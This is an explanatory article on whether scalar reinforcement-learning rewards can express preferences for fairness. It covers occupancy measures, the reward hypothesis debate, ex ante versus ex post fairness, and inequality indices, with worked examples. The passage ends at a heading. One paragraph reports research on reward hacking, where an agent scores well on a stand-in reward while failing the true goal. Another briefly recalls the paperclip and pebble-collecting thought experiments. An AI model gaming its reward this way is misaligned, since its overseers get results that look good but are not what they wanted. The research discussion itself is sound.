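# Can a scalar reward express how evenly an AI agent's effects should be distributed?

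## Background: rewards, policies and what it means to capture a preference

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list, and it is the designer's only way to tell the agent what to aim for. When DeepMind trained its program AlphaZero to play Go, the reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021).

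Many goals do not reduce so neatly to a total. Someone who uses an agent to distribute water, hospital appointments or job advertisements usually cares who receives them as well as how much is distributed, and may accept a smaller total for a more even spread. Whether a scalar reward can express that preference is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

### A truck and two villages

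The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

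Suppose a water truck serves two villages, East and West. The state is the village where the truck is each morning. During the day it fills that village's tanks, and at night it either stays or drives to the other village. It starts in East. The road there is better, so the truck delivers 3,000 litres on a day in East and 2,000 on a day in West. The designer, who has not yet thought about evenness, sets the reward at 3 for a day in East and 2 for a day in West.

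A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it draws the action at random. It is stationary if it looks only at the present state and ignores the past. A run (many papers write "trajectory") is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as East, cross, West, cross, East and so on without end. The return of a run is its discounted total of reward:

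G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, water delivered tomorrow counts nine tenths as much as water delivered today. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Alternatives include a plain sum up to a fixed end and a long-run average per step. Since a policy and its environment may both involve chance, the score of a policy π is its expected return, J(π). A reward ranks one policy above another when the first has a higher J.

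### From runs to visit counts

J looks like a complicated average over infinitely many runs. There is a simpler way to write it, which nearly everything about evenness later depends on. For each state and action, add up the discounted probability that the policy is there, taking that action, at each time t:

d(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This list of numbers is the occupancy measure. It records how often, on average over chance, the policy visits each state and action, with early visits counting for more. (Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, also index it by the next state. The shorter form is enough when the reward depends only on state and action.) The link to expected return takes three steps. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

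J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[r(sₜ,aₜ)].

The expected reward at time t is each possible reward times its probability:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a).

Now swap the order of the two sums, which is legitimate because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The reward r(s,a) does not depend on t and comes out in front, and what remains behind it is d(s,a):

J(π) = Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ r(s,a) d(s,a).

The proofs in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) rely on splitting the evaluation of a policy into two steps. The first turns the policy into a list of visit counts, and the second applies a linear function to that list. In the truck problem, the reward ignores the action, so the first step only needs to count discounted days in each village.

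| Policy | Days in East | Days in West | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in East for good | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Cross on the first night, then stay in West | 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Cross every night | 5.26 | 4.74 | 25.26 |
| Toss a coin every night | 5.5 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

The return is the sum of each entry in d multiplied by the matching entry in r. Because the entries in r are fixed, the tenth day in East is worth exactly as much as the first, however long West has gone without one.

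Suppose the truck tosses a coin once, on the first night, to decide whether to spend the remaining nights in East or in West. Its expected visit counts are halfway between the first two rows of the table, at 5.5 for East and 4.5 for West. Because the reward for a visit doesn't depend on earlier visits, its expected return is also halfway, at 25.5. Different rewards would change all three returns, but the coin-toss policy's return would still be the average of the other two. So no r(s,a) on these states can reproduce the preference of a designer who likes the coin toss better than both of the policies it mixes.

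The occupancy measure also omits how outcomes vary between runs. A truck that leaves East with probability 1/11 each night and never returns has the same visit counts for every state and action as the truck that tosses a coin once, so the two have the same return under every possible reward. But with the single toss, West stays dry forever in half of all runs, whereas the other truck is certain to reach West eventually. The single toss requires memory of whether the coin has already been tossed. Subramani and colleagues prove that no such pair exists among stationary policies, since two of them share an occupancy measure only if they produce the same probabilities over runs.

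### The reward hypothesis and the reply to it

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. Lecture slides from McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) credit it to Sutton and to a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain why the hypothesis matters. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

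*Reward is enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, makes a different claim, that the abilities we associate with intelligence arise in the service of maximising some reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff about the location. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing this claim with the older hypothesis, but they rely on the older one in passing when they write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk.

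Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute that passage in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They grant that a designer can add up several objectives with weights, but argue that weighted sums cannot reach every good compromise. In the truck example, days in East can be one objective and days in West another. If East has the larger weight, the best policy stays in East. If West does, the best policy crosses at once and stays there. With equal weights every policy ties, so no choice of weights singles out an even split.

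Vamplew and colleagues' own version concerns the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. Where the front curves inward, no linear weighting makes the policies there optimal. When the objectives are expected totals, these inward curves exist only if policies are deterministic, because mixing policies at random fills them in. The tie in the truck problem remains even with mixing. They add that a strict order of priority, in which the second objective matters only to break ties on the first, cannot in general be represented by a single number.

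A designer could combine the objectives with a nonlinear formula and give the agent the result as its reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe what this requires in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post from January 2022. The designer has to total each objective outside the agent and give it the combined score only at the end of the episode, which makes learning slow. If the environment involves chance, the agent also needs the running totals in its state, because the best next action depends on them. An agent that receives only the combined score can maximise the expected value of that score, but not the score calculated from the expected value of each objective, which may require different behaviour. They also recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

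Parts of the reply are about safety and biology rather than what a reward can express. The safety part concerns an agent imagined by Silver and colleagues, which earns +1 per round pebble and ends up founding a corporation to collect them. The forum post likens this to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues them without limit. The biological point is that animals handle hunger, thirst and pain through separate systems, but this doesn't settle whether a single number could serve the same purpose.

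Skalse and Abate rejected the reward hypothesis most bluntly, in their 2022 workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which it holds rather than calling it true or false. They showed that a Markov reward can represent preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms, provided the discount can vary from step to step. Most later authors assume some limit of this kind. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) propose dropping two of the three dogmas and keeping the third, the reward hypothesis, while acknowledging its limits.

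By September 2026, researchers had moved on to comparing languages for goals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a reward as notation. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and a reward function gets its meaning from the preference over policies that it represents. They list average reward, constrained objectives, risk-sensitive objectives and strict priority orders as more expressive than Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 such languages pair by pair and concluded that none is both dominant in what it can express and straightforward to optimise. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes an agent that selects its own reward, although here too, including the selection in a larger state gives an ordinary MDP.

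If a preference breaks the axioms, the mathematics does not determine whether scalar rewards are too limited or the preference is unreasonable. Subramani and colleagues raise this question about their own counterexamples, and it also applies to a preference for evenness.

### Three meanings of "capture"

People who disagree about whether rewards can capture a goal often mean different things by "capture". Silver and colleagues remark that a designer can in principle encode any behaviour by choosing a reward that induces it. This is true of deterministic stationary policies if "capture" has its weakest meaning, which is that the desired policy is optimal under the reward.

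Skalse and Abate construct the reward by setting it to 0 whenever the agent takes the action that the desired policy would take in that state, and to −1 otherwise. The desired policy then receives 0, and any policy with some probability of acting differently in a state it visits receives less. For example, a reward of 0 for crossing and −1 for staying makes the truck cross every night. This construction works in every MDP, but it is nearly trivial, because the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. Bowling and colleagues make a similar complaint about defining goals by behaviour, which is that the agent has nothing left to compute except the policy it already has.

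Even in this weak sense, a reward can't capture every preference. No reward makes "toss a coin every night" the only optimal policy. If an optimal policy sometimes stays and sometimes crosses, then staying and crossing must both be optimal actions in that state, so a truck that always stays is optimal as well. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. They also mention "always go in the same direction", which fails because a reward that makes always-left and always-right both optimal also makes every mixture of left and right optimal. The inability to single out a random policy is already a loss for anyone who thinks a fair lottery is the right way to allocate something indivisible.

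A stronger requirement is that the reward rank all policies, including bad ones, as the designer would. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, motivate this requirement with a textbook four-by-three grid world that has a goal in one square and a fire in another. Suppose the designer specifies only that the agent should reach the goal as fast as possible. That identifies the best policy, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that idles at the start, as most people would want it to.

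This matters in practice because training usually stops short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate point to robotics, where finding the globally best policy is typically infeasible, so the reward has to correctly order the imperfect policies that training might produce. The recipe reward for the truck misorders two policies that fall short of crossing every night. Under the first, the truck crosses, from either side, on one night in twenty, and spends 7.6 discounted days in East and 2.4 in West. Under the second, it crosses on the first night and then stays in West, which gives 1 discounted day in East and 9 in West. A designer who wants an even split would prefer the first policy, but the reward gives it −9.5 and the second −9. Training that improves the score can therefore move the truck from the better policy to the worse one, even though the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted.

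Research on reward hacking, in which an agent does well on a stand-in for the true goal and badly on the goal itself, relies on the same comparison of policies. Skalse and co-authors (2022) called a stand-in reward hackable if, for some pair of policies, it ranks the truly worse one strictly higher. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the existence of such a pair does not determine whether the trained policy is good, bad or disastrous. In the example of the two trucks, too, the misranking does harm only if training passes through that region. But work of this kind, such as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), generally assumes that a true reward exists and is merely too complex to write down. The question of expressiveness comes before that assumption, because if no reward ranks policies as the designer does, there is no true reward for the stand-in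 to approximate.

A designer may instead start from runs. In the version that Abel and colleagues study, the designer orders runs of some fixed length, and a reward captures the order if the discounted returns fall in the same order. This suits goals that concern how things went along the way, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, alternatively, a nearer target within twenty. (For each of their notions of a task, they show that some cases lie beyond any Markov reward.)

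Two rewards can rank runs identically and still rank policies differently, because in a world with chance a policy produces a probability distribution over runs. Suppose a single delivery can leave a village with a poor, a middling or a good supply. One reward values these at 0, 1 and 10, another at 0, 9 and 10. Both put the outcomes in the same order, but given a choice between a certain middling supply and an even chance of poor or good, an agent with the first reward gambles and an agent with the second takes the middling supply. Bowling and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by starting from preferences over probability distributions of histories, so the designer must specify at the start how a gamble compares with a sure thing.

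## Stating the concern: what is shared, among whom, over what period, and before or after chance

A designer who wants evenness has to specify more than how a gamble compares with a sure thing. The designer also has to say what quantity the agent's actions distribute, among whom (or what), over what period, and whether evenness concerns what people can expect before chance resolves or what they end up with. "Share the water fairly" could refer to litres or litres per head, to villages or households, and to each day or the whole dry season, and it could permit or forbid deciding by coin toss. Until the designer settles these questions, there is no definite preference for a reward to capture.

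### What is shared

The quantity being shared is often a benefit. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a logistics company whose agent maximises completed deliveries. The total rises, but service to some locations gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those locations, the agent neglects others.

What is shared can also be a harm. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider a company that has to assign three employees to three tasks involving toxic substances, and so distributes the dose among them.

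*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that tries to increase human power and to spread it. It measures power by how many goals a person could reach, on a logarithmic scale. Someone who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has 2 bits of power, and someone with eight such options has 3. The gap between 4 options and 8 is one bit, and so is the gap between 400 and 800, so designers who count bits will disagree with those who count options about how uneven the same situation is.

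Even when the thing being shared is a simple benefit, we need to choose a unit for measuring it. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues give an example in *Fairness in Cooperative Multiagent Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*, in which seven houses, four tower buildings and three villas need supplies. Three deliveries to each type would be even by count, but they would cover every villa and leave out four of the seven houses. Chouaki and colleagues instead compare the proportion of each type served, adjusted for what the delivery agents could have managed.

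*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) puts the choice of what to measure in its own function. This "status function" takes everything that has happened so far and returns one number per person for how well that person is doing, such as a count of items received, a total of rewards or a measure of envy. A separate function turns those numbers into a judgement of the whole. Two designers who agree that only the worst-off person matters can still rank policies differently if they choose different status functions and so disagree about who is worst off.

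### Among whom

The recipients may be individuals, groups or places. In the water truck example, each place is also a state, so evenness between the two villages is evenness between their visit counts. Recipients need not be human. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a fairness objective to the populations of sea otters and northern abalone, which the otters eat.

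A score that compares groups does not measure inequality within them. Alamdari and colleagues simulate a bank that lends to applicants from two groups, and score its fairness by the gap between the total number of loans each group receives. A bank that made all its loans to one favoured applicant in each group could still get a perfect score.

The designer may also overlook people who were never meant to receive anything. *Be Considerate* (2021) argues that an agent should consider its effects on the wellbeing and agency of everyone else in its environment, and on passive processes such as waterways, since an effect that is good for one party may be bad for another. Suppose a family lives beside the road between East and West, and the truck wakes them whenever it passes. Crossing every night divides the days almost evenly between the villages but is the worst policy for the family, so whether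 it counts as even depends on whether the designer includes the family in the comparison.

The list of recipients can also change. *The Fairness Fair* (2023) discusses people who arrive after an allocation and people who depart, leaving their share behind. A designer then has to decide whether a newcomer starts level with everyone else or has a claim to what the others received earlier.

Effects can also be spread evenly over time, which can conflict with spreading them evenly across people. Heitzig and Potham compare two histories of two people over two moments. In the first history, one person has 1 bit of power and then 2, while the other has 2 and then 1. In the second history, both people have 1 bit and then 2. The second history keeps the two people equal at every moment, but Heitzig and Potham prefer the first because overall power stays the same from one moment to the next.

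Their formula penalizes each moment by the sum of 2^(−W) over people, where W is a person's power in bits. Taking turns gives a penalty of 0.75 at both moments, and rising together gives 1 and then 0.5, so both histories total 1.5. The formula breaks this tie by raising each moment's penalty to an exponent above 1 before adding, which makes one bad moment count for more. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, the total penalty is 1.125 for taking turns and 1.25 for rising together.

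### Over what period

Alamdari and colleagues describe two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country throughout. Both plans end with 40,000 doses in each country, so a designer who looks only at the final totals would see no difference between them, even though B waits two months for its first doses under the first plan.

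Suppose the designer instead notes the smaller of the two running totals at the end of each month. Serving A first gives 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000. Serving both at once gives 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. Alamdari and colleagues call fairness "long-term" if it is judged at the end, "periodic" if it is judged at regular intervals, "anytime" if it is judged at every step, and "bounded" if it is judged at points fixed by some condition, such as each millionth dose. COVAX, the international programme for Covid vaccines, aimed for periodic or anytime fairness. Participating countries were supposed to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

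Reducing each month to a single number removes the record of who did badly. If one month favours A and the next favours B by the same amount, some people would say the two months cancel out. But the designer's record shows only two equally uneven months, just as it would if B had lost out both times. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define a balance for each person, which adds up over time how far that person's status is above or below the average.

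A designer who requires evenness at every step still has to consider which period to use, because step-by-step evenness may not produce evenness over longer periods. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites earlier work on a simple dynamic model in which repeatedly applying a rule that is fair at each step can cause stagnation and widen the disparities between populations.

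### Before or after chance: two days of help

Suppose that on each of two days an assistant can give one unit of help to either A or B, but cannot split it between them. Welfare is the smaller of their two-day totals, so helping each person once scores 1 and helping the same person twice scores 0.

The assistant could always help A. It could also toss one coin and help the winner on both days. A third policy is to alternate, helping A on the first day and B on the second. A fourth is to toss a coin each day and help that day's winner.

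To judge equal results (often called "ex post" fairness), the designer calculates the welfare of each run and averages over runs. Always helping A gives totals of 2 and 0, so it scores 0. The single toss gives one person 2 and the other 0, so it also scores 0. Alternating always scores 1. With a fresh coin toss each day, one person wins both days half the time, which scores 0, and each wins one day the other half, which scores 1, so the average is 0.5.

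To judge equal chances ("ex ante" fairness), the designer first averages each person's total over runs, then takes the smaller average. With a single toss, A and B can each expect one unit, so the score is 1. The same holds if a new coin is tossed each day.

A designer could also apply the welfare function to each day's help separately and add up the results. Each day somebody gets nothing, so the smaller amount is 0, and every policy scores 0.

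| Policy | Equal results | Equal chances | Day by day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One toss, winner gets both days | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh coin each day | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The equal-results score is an average over runs. Flipping a fresh coin each time scores 0.5, even though half of the runs are as lopsided as always helping A. Someone who wants every run to be even wants more than this column measures.

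The same disagreement arises in a single decision about where to build something. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies where to put a facility when each person's outcome is measured by their distance to it. For example, a clinic might serve two people who live 2 km apart. If it is built at the midpoint, it is 1 km from both. If a coin toss decides whose home it is built next to, each person's expected distance is also 1 km, so the toss is as good as the midpoint when judged by the larger of the two expected distances. But one person always ends up 2 km away, so the toss is twice as bad when judged by the distance we expect the farther person to travel.

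In these two examples the lottery at best ties with the even option, but it wins under equal chances if its total is slightly larger. Chouaki and colleagues compare a guaranteed 5 units for each of two objectives with an even chance of (11, 0) or (0, 11), using the product of the two amounts as the welfare function. Under equal chances, the lottery scores 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 and the guaranteed split scores 25. Under equal results, the lottery scores 0.

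How far the two judgements differ also depends on the period. If A and B go through the single-toss policy fifty times, with a new toss each time, the smaller of their totals after a hundred days averages about 44 units out of a possible 50. After one round, the smaller total is 0. So a designer can expect equal chances to produce fairly equal results if the policy will be used many times on the same people, but not if each round involves a different pair.

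### Three operations and their order

All the scores in the table come from three operations: averaging over chance (written E), summing over time (Σ), and applying the welfare function (W). If xₜ is the list of what each person gets on day t, then

equal results = E[ W( Σₜ xₜ ) ]

equal chances = W( E[ Σₜ xₜ ] )

day by day = E[ Σₜ W(xₜ) ].

Averaging and summing can be swapped without changing the result, as in the derivation of visit counts, but the position of W matters. W comes last in equal chances, first in the day-by-day reading, and after the sum but before the average in equal results.

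The last possibility is to average over chance, apply W to each day's expected help, and then sum the results. The policies score 0, 1, 0 and 1, in the order of the table. This is the only reading on which alternating does worse than tossing a coin, because with alternating everyone knows in advance who will get nothing each day.

Research on reinforcement learning with several objectives calls equal chances "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and equal results "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). Mertens and colleagues add "returns of scalarised rewards" (RSR) for the day-by-day reading. If W is linear, such as a plain total, all three give the same score, so the order does not matter. If W is concave, meaning that it has diminishing returns, as the smaller total does, the equal-results score cannot exceed the equal-chances score. Fan and colleagues derive this from Jensen's inequality.

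Mertens and colleagues trained agents on their toxic-task problem under each reading. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and more skilled employees take in less. The harm scores rise steeply around a dose of 25 for a day and 400 for a thirty-day month. Under the day-by-day reading, the agent mostly left people on the tasks that suited their skills. On these figures, the most skilled employee, if kept on the most toxic task, takes in about 17.5 a day, below the daily threshold, but about 525 over the month, above the monthly one.

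Judging each month's totals produced a rota that kept everyone near 400 but exceeded the daily limit on some days. When the agent worked from long-run averages, it rotated the two more skilled employees and sacrificed the third. This uneven outcome probably arose because the harm scores flatten out at high doses, so pushing one person far past the threshold raises the score little more than pushing them just past it. The experiment is a small proof of concept with three random seeds, but it shows that the order can change what an agent learns to do.

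### Choosing an order by accident

A designer who writes a welfare function directly into the per-step reward has chosen the day-by-day reading. In the two-day example, every policy then earns 0, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A designer who uses an existing algorithm for fairness across objectives will probably get equal chances, since, as Chouaki and colleagues observe, research in that area has concentrated on SER and mostly ignored ESR.

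Siddique and colleagues slip from one order to another within a single paper. They want to steer an already trained agent towards fairness. Their stated goal is to maximise the welfare of expected returns, which means equal chances, and they reject expected welfare because they say it cannot guarantee fairness. They then set the reward at each step to the change in the welfare of the running totals. Over a run, these rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals minus its starting value. An agent that maximises the expected sum therefore maximises expected welfare, which means equal results, but Siddique and colleagues describe this as equivalent to their original goal.

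If the welfare function is the smaller total, the single coin toss scores 1 on the stated goal and 0 on the reward. The paper's own welfare function gives some weight to everyone, so the gap is smaller but still exists. For evaluation, the paper averages the returns over 100 runs and then applies the welfare function. This tests whether chances are equal, while the reward used for steering measures whether results are equal.

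The two would match if every run came out the same, but average totals, like the truck's visit counts, don't show how runs differ. To tell the single toss from alternation, the designer has to keep each run's totals.

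## Choosing a measure of unevenness and seeing what its axioms commit you to

Once the designer has each person's total for a run, say 1, 4 and 7 units for three people, they need a rule for comparing that list with others. Economists have studied such rules for about a century, mostly for incomes. They write down axioms, which are properties that a rule should have, and work out which formulas satisfy them. A few modest-sounding axioms together often leave a single formula, or a family with one adjustable number. A designer who picks a familiar index therefore also settles many comparisons they never considered.

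An inequality index measures only unevenness, and a higher value means a less even list. A welfare function measures how good the list is overall, so it also depends on the amounts. An agent whose only goal is to lower an inequality index can cut (2, 4, 6) to (2, 2, 2), which brings every standard index to 0 and helps nobody. So a reward needs a welfare function, although you can often derive either from the other.

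### Axioms that most indices share

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the list, μ its mean and I the index. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, a short survey of the field, starts with anonymity (also called symmetry), which requires that swapping people's amounts leaves the index unchanged, so I(1, 4, 7) = I(7, 1, 4). This rules out favouritism, but also any attention to need or earlier claims, unless the designer has already built those into the amounts, as Alamdari and colleagues do with their status function.

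Replication invariance requires that copying the whole population leave measured unevenness unchanged, so I(1, 4, 7) = I(1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7). Without it, a designer could not compare unevenness in a village of 300 people with unevenness in one of 3,000.

The transfer principle is what makes an index a measure of unevenness at all. If person i has less than person j, and an amount δ passes from j to i without their swapping ranks, inequality falls:

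I(…, xᵢ + δ, …, xⱼ − δ, …) < I(…, xᵢ, …, xⱼ, …), where 0 < δ ≤ (xⱼ − xᵢ)/2.

Hugh Dalton proposed the transfer principle in 1920. Under this principle, a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two. It applies to every pair, including the two richest people, and a fair number of people reject it in economists' questionnaires.

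### Ratios or differences

An inequality index is scale invariant if multiplying everyone's amount by the same positive number leaves it unchanged, so that I(λx₁, …, λxₙ) = I(x₁, …, xₙ) for any λ above 0. It is translation invariant if adding the same amount to everyone's total leaves it unchanged, so that I(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = I(x₁, …, xₙ). No index can have both properties and satisfy the transfer principle. Scaling (0, 10) down to (0, 8) and then giving everyone 1 produces (1, 9), so an index with both properties would rate (0, 10) and (1, 9) as equally uneven. But transferring 1 from the person with 10 to the person with 0 also produces (1, 9), and under the transfer principle this must reduce inequality.

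Serge-Christophe Kolm, who developed the translation-invariant approach in the 1970s, recalled that the agreements after the French general strike of 1968 raised all pay by 13 per cent. Many low-paid workers felt cheated because the gap in francs had grown. Kolm called scale-invariant measures "rightist" and translation-invariant ones "leftist".

Both axioms lead to odd results in extreme cases. Subramanian (2014), in *Dividing a cake (or) Distributional values in the measurement of economic inequality*, considers a move from (1, 100) to (2, 105). A scale-invariant index shows a large improvement because the poorer person's amount doubles, even though that person receives only 1 of the 6 new units. Scale invariance also makes (0, 1) and (0, 100) equally unequal. Translation invariance makes (0, 1) as unequal as (99, 100), which hardly differs from the perfectly equal (100, 100).

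Cowell points out that scale invariance is natural when the only change is a conversion from one currency to another, but less so when a society grows richer. An agent's actions change real amounts, so its designer faces the second case. Someone who objects to giving East 2,000 more litres and West 200 more, on the grounds that East already had ten times as much, does not hold a scale-invariant view.

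### From welfare to an index, and back

In his 1970 paper on measuring inequality, Anthony Atkinson starts from a welfare function W and finds the equal amount per person, ξ, that would be just as good as the actual list, so that W(ξ, …, ξ) = W(x₁, …, xₙ). If W is the product of the amounts, (1, 4, 7) scores 28. Three equal amounts of about 3.04 give the same score, so ξ is about 3.04, while the mean, μ, is 4. By this standard, the designer would give up about 24 per cent of the total to have the rest shared equally. Atkinson's index is that fraction, 1 − ξ/μ.

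Atkinson's family, in the form that Cowell gives, is

A = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)).

The parameter ε > 0 sets the degree of aversion to inequality. At ε = 1 the formula becomes 1 − G/μ, where G is the geometric mean, as in the example. As ε grows, the lowest amounts matter more, and in the limit only the lowest amount matters. Atkinson took the idea from the theory of risk, where the same formulas describe how much of an expected gain a cautious person would give up for certainty.

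The translation-invariant counterpart is the Kolm index, or Kolm-Pollak index:

K = (1/κ) ln[ (1/n) Σ e^(κ(μ − xᵢ)) ].

Here K equals μ − ξ, so it is an amount rather than a fraction, and κ plays the part of ε.

The Gini index is the average absolute difference between two people drawn at random (with replacement), divided by twice the mean:

G = (1/(2n²μ)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

It has a welfare function as well, μ(1 − G). For three people this equals (5 × lowest + 3 × middle + 1 × highest)/9. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, studied the rules that result from allowing other weights. Sort the amounts from lowest to highest, and the generalised Gini welfare function is

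W = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, used this rule to train agents because they wanted three properties: nobody's gain should lower the score, people in the same position should be treated the same, and the transfer principle should hold. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, justify it in the same way. The rule approaches the mean when the weights are nearly equal and the minimum when nearly all the weight is on w₁.

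The minimum is a cruder rule, since (1, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 7) tie. Leximin breaks this tie by comparing the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. But leximin prefers 1 for everyone to a list where one person has 0 and all the others have 100, as Weng (2019) observes in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*.

### One transfer, and two lists on which the measures disagree

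Moving one unit from the best-off person to the worst-off turns (1, 4, 7) into (2, 4, 6). For the Gini index, the gaps between pairs are 3, 3 and 6 before the transfer and 2, 2 and 4 after it, so their sum falls from 12 to 8. Each pair appears twice in the double sum, which is divided by 2n²μ = 72, so the index falls from 24/72 to 16/72. For the Atkinson index with ε = 1, the geometric mean rises from 3.04 to 3.63, and the index falls from 0.241 to 0.091.

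The table adds two more lists with the same total. The generalised entropy index (defined below) uses a parameter of 2, the Kolm index uses κ = 1, and the generalised Gini uses weights of 3, 2 and 1. The top four rows are indices, where a lower value means a more even distribution, and the bottom three are welfare functions, where a higher value is better.

| Measure | (1, 4, 7) | (2, 4, 6) | (1, 5, 6) | (2, 2, 8) |
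| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.333 |
| Atkinson index | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.223 | 0.206 |
| Generalised entropy index | 0.188 | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.250 |
| Kolm index | 1.95 | 1.04 | 1.93 | 1.60 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Product (Nash welfare) | 28 | 48 | 30 | 32 |
| Generalised Gini welfare | 18 | 20 | 19 | 18 |

In every row, (2, 4, 6) scores better than (1, 4, 7) because its Lorenz curve is higher. The Lorenz curve of a list gives the share of the total held by the poorest person, the poorest two and so on. Those shares are 1/12 and 5/12 for (1, 4, 7), and 2/12 and 6/12 for (2, 4, 6). When two lists have the same mean, as these do, and one has the higher curve throughout, every index that respects the transfer principle ranks them the same way.

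The curves of (1, 5, 6) and (2, 2, 8) cross, because the poorest person has a larger share in (2, 2, 8) but the poorest two together have a larger share in (1, 5, 6). The transfer principle does not rank such a pair. (1, 5, 6) is better by the Gini and generalised entropy indices and the generalised Gini function, while (2, 2, 8) is better by the other four measures. Until a designer has a view about which of the two is better, they have no reason to choose one measure over another.

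### Splitting inequality between groups

The generalised entropy family is

GE = (1/(α² − α)) [ (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ].

The index is sensitive to transfers among the rich when α is high and to transfers among the poor when α is negative. At α = 2 it is half the square of the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The formula is undefined at α = 0 and α = 1, where its limits are two indices that the economist Henri Theil introduced. For α below 1, the index ranks lists exactly as Atkinson's index with ε = 1 − α does.

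Shorrocks (1980) showed in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures* that this one-parameter family contains the only scale-invariant indices that can be decomposed by group. Each index equals a weighted sum of the inequality within each group, plus the inequality that would remain if everyone had their own group's mean.

Suppose East has three people with (1, 5, 6) and West has two with (2, 2). At α = 0, overall inequality is 0.206. Inequality within East is 0.253, which contributes 0.152 to the total because East has three fifths of the people. West contributes nothing, and the difference between the village means contributes the remaining 0.054. A designer who compares only the villages' averages therefore sees about a quarter of the inequality.

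Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, then required only that we can calculate the overall value by some formula from each group's size, mean and inequality. This weaker condition admits almost no new indices, because any index that meets it is a decomposable index on a different scale, for example its square or its logarithm.

The Gini index fails even this. If East changes from (1, 5, 6) to (2, 2, 8) while West stays at (2, 2), East's Gini index rises from 0.278 to 0.333, West's stays at 0, and neither mean changes. Yet the index for all five people falls from 0.325 to 0.300. Two agents that each tried to lower the Gini index of one village could therefore raise it for the region as a whole.

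### Separability forces a sum

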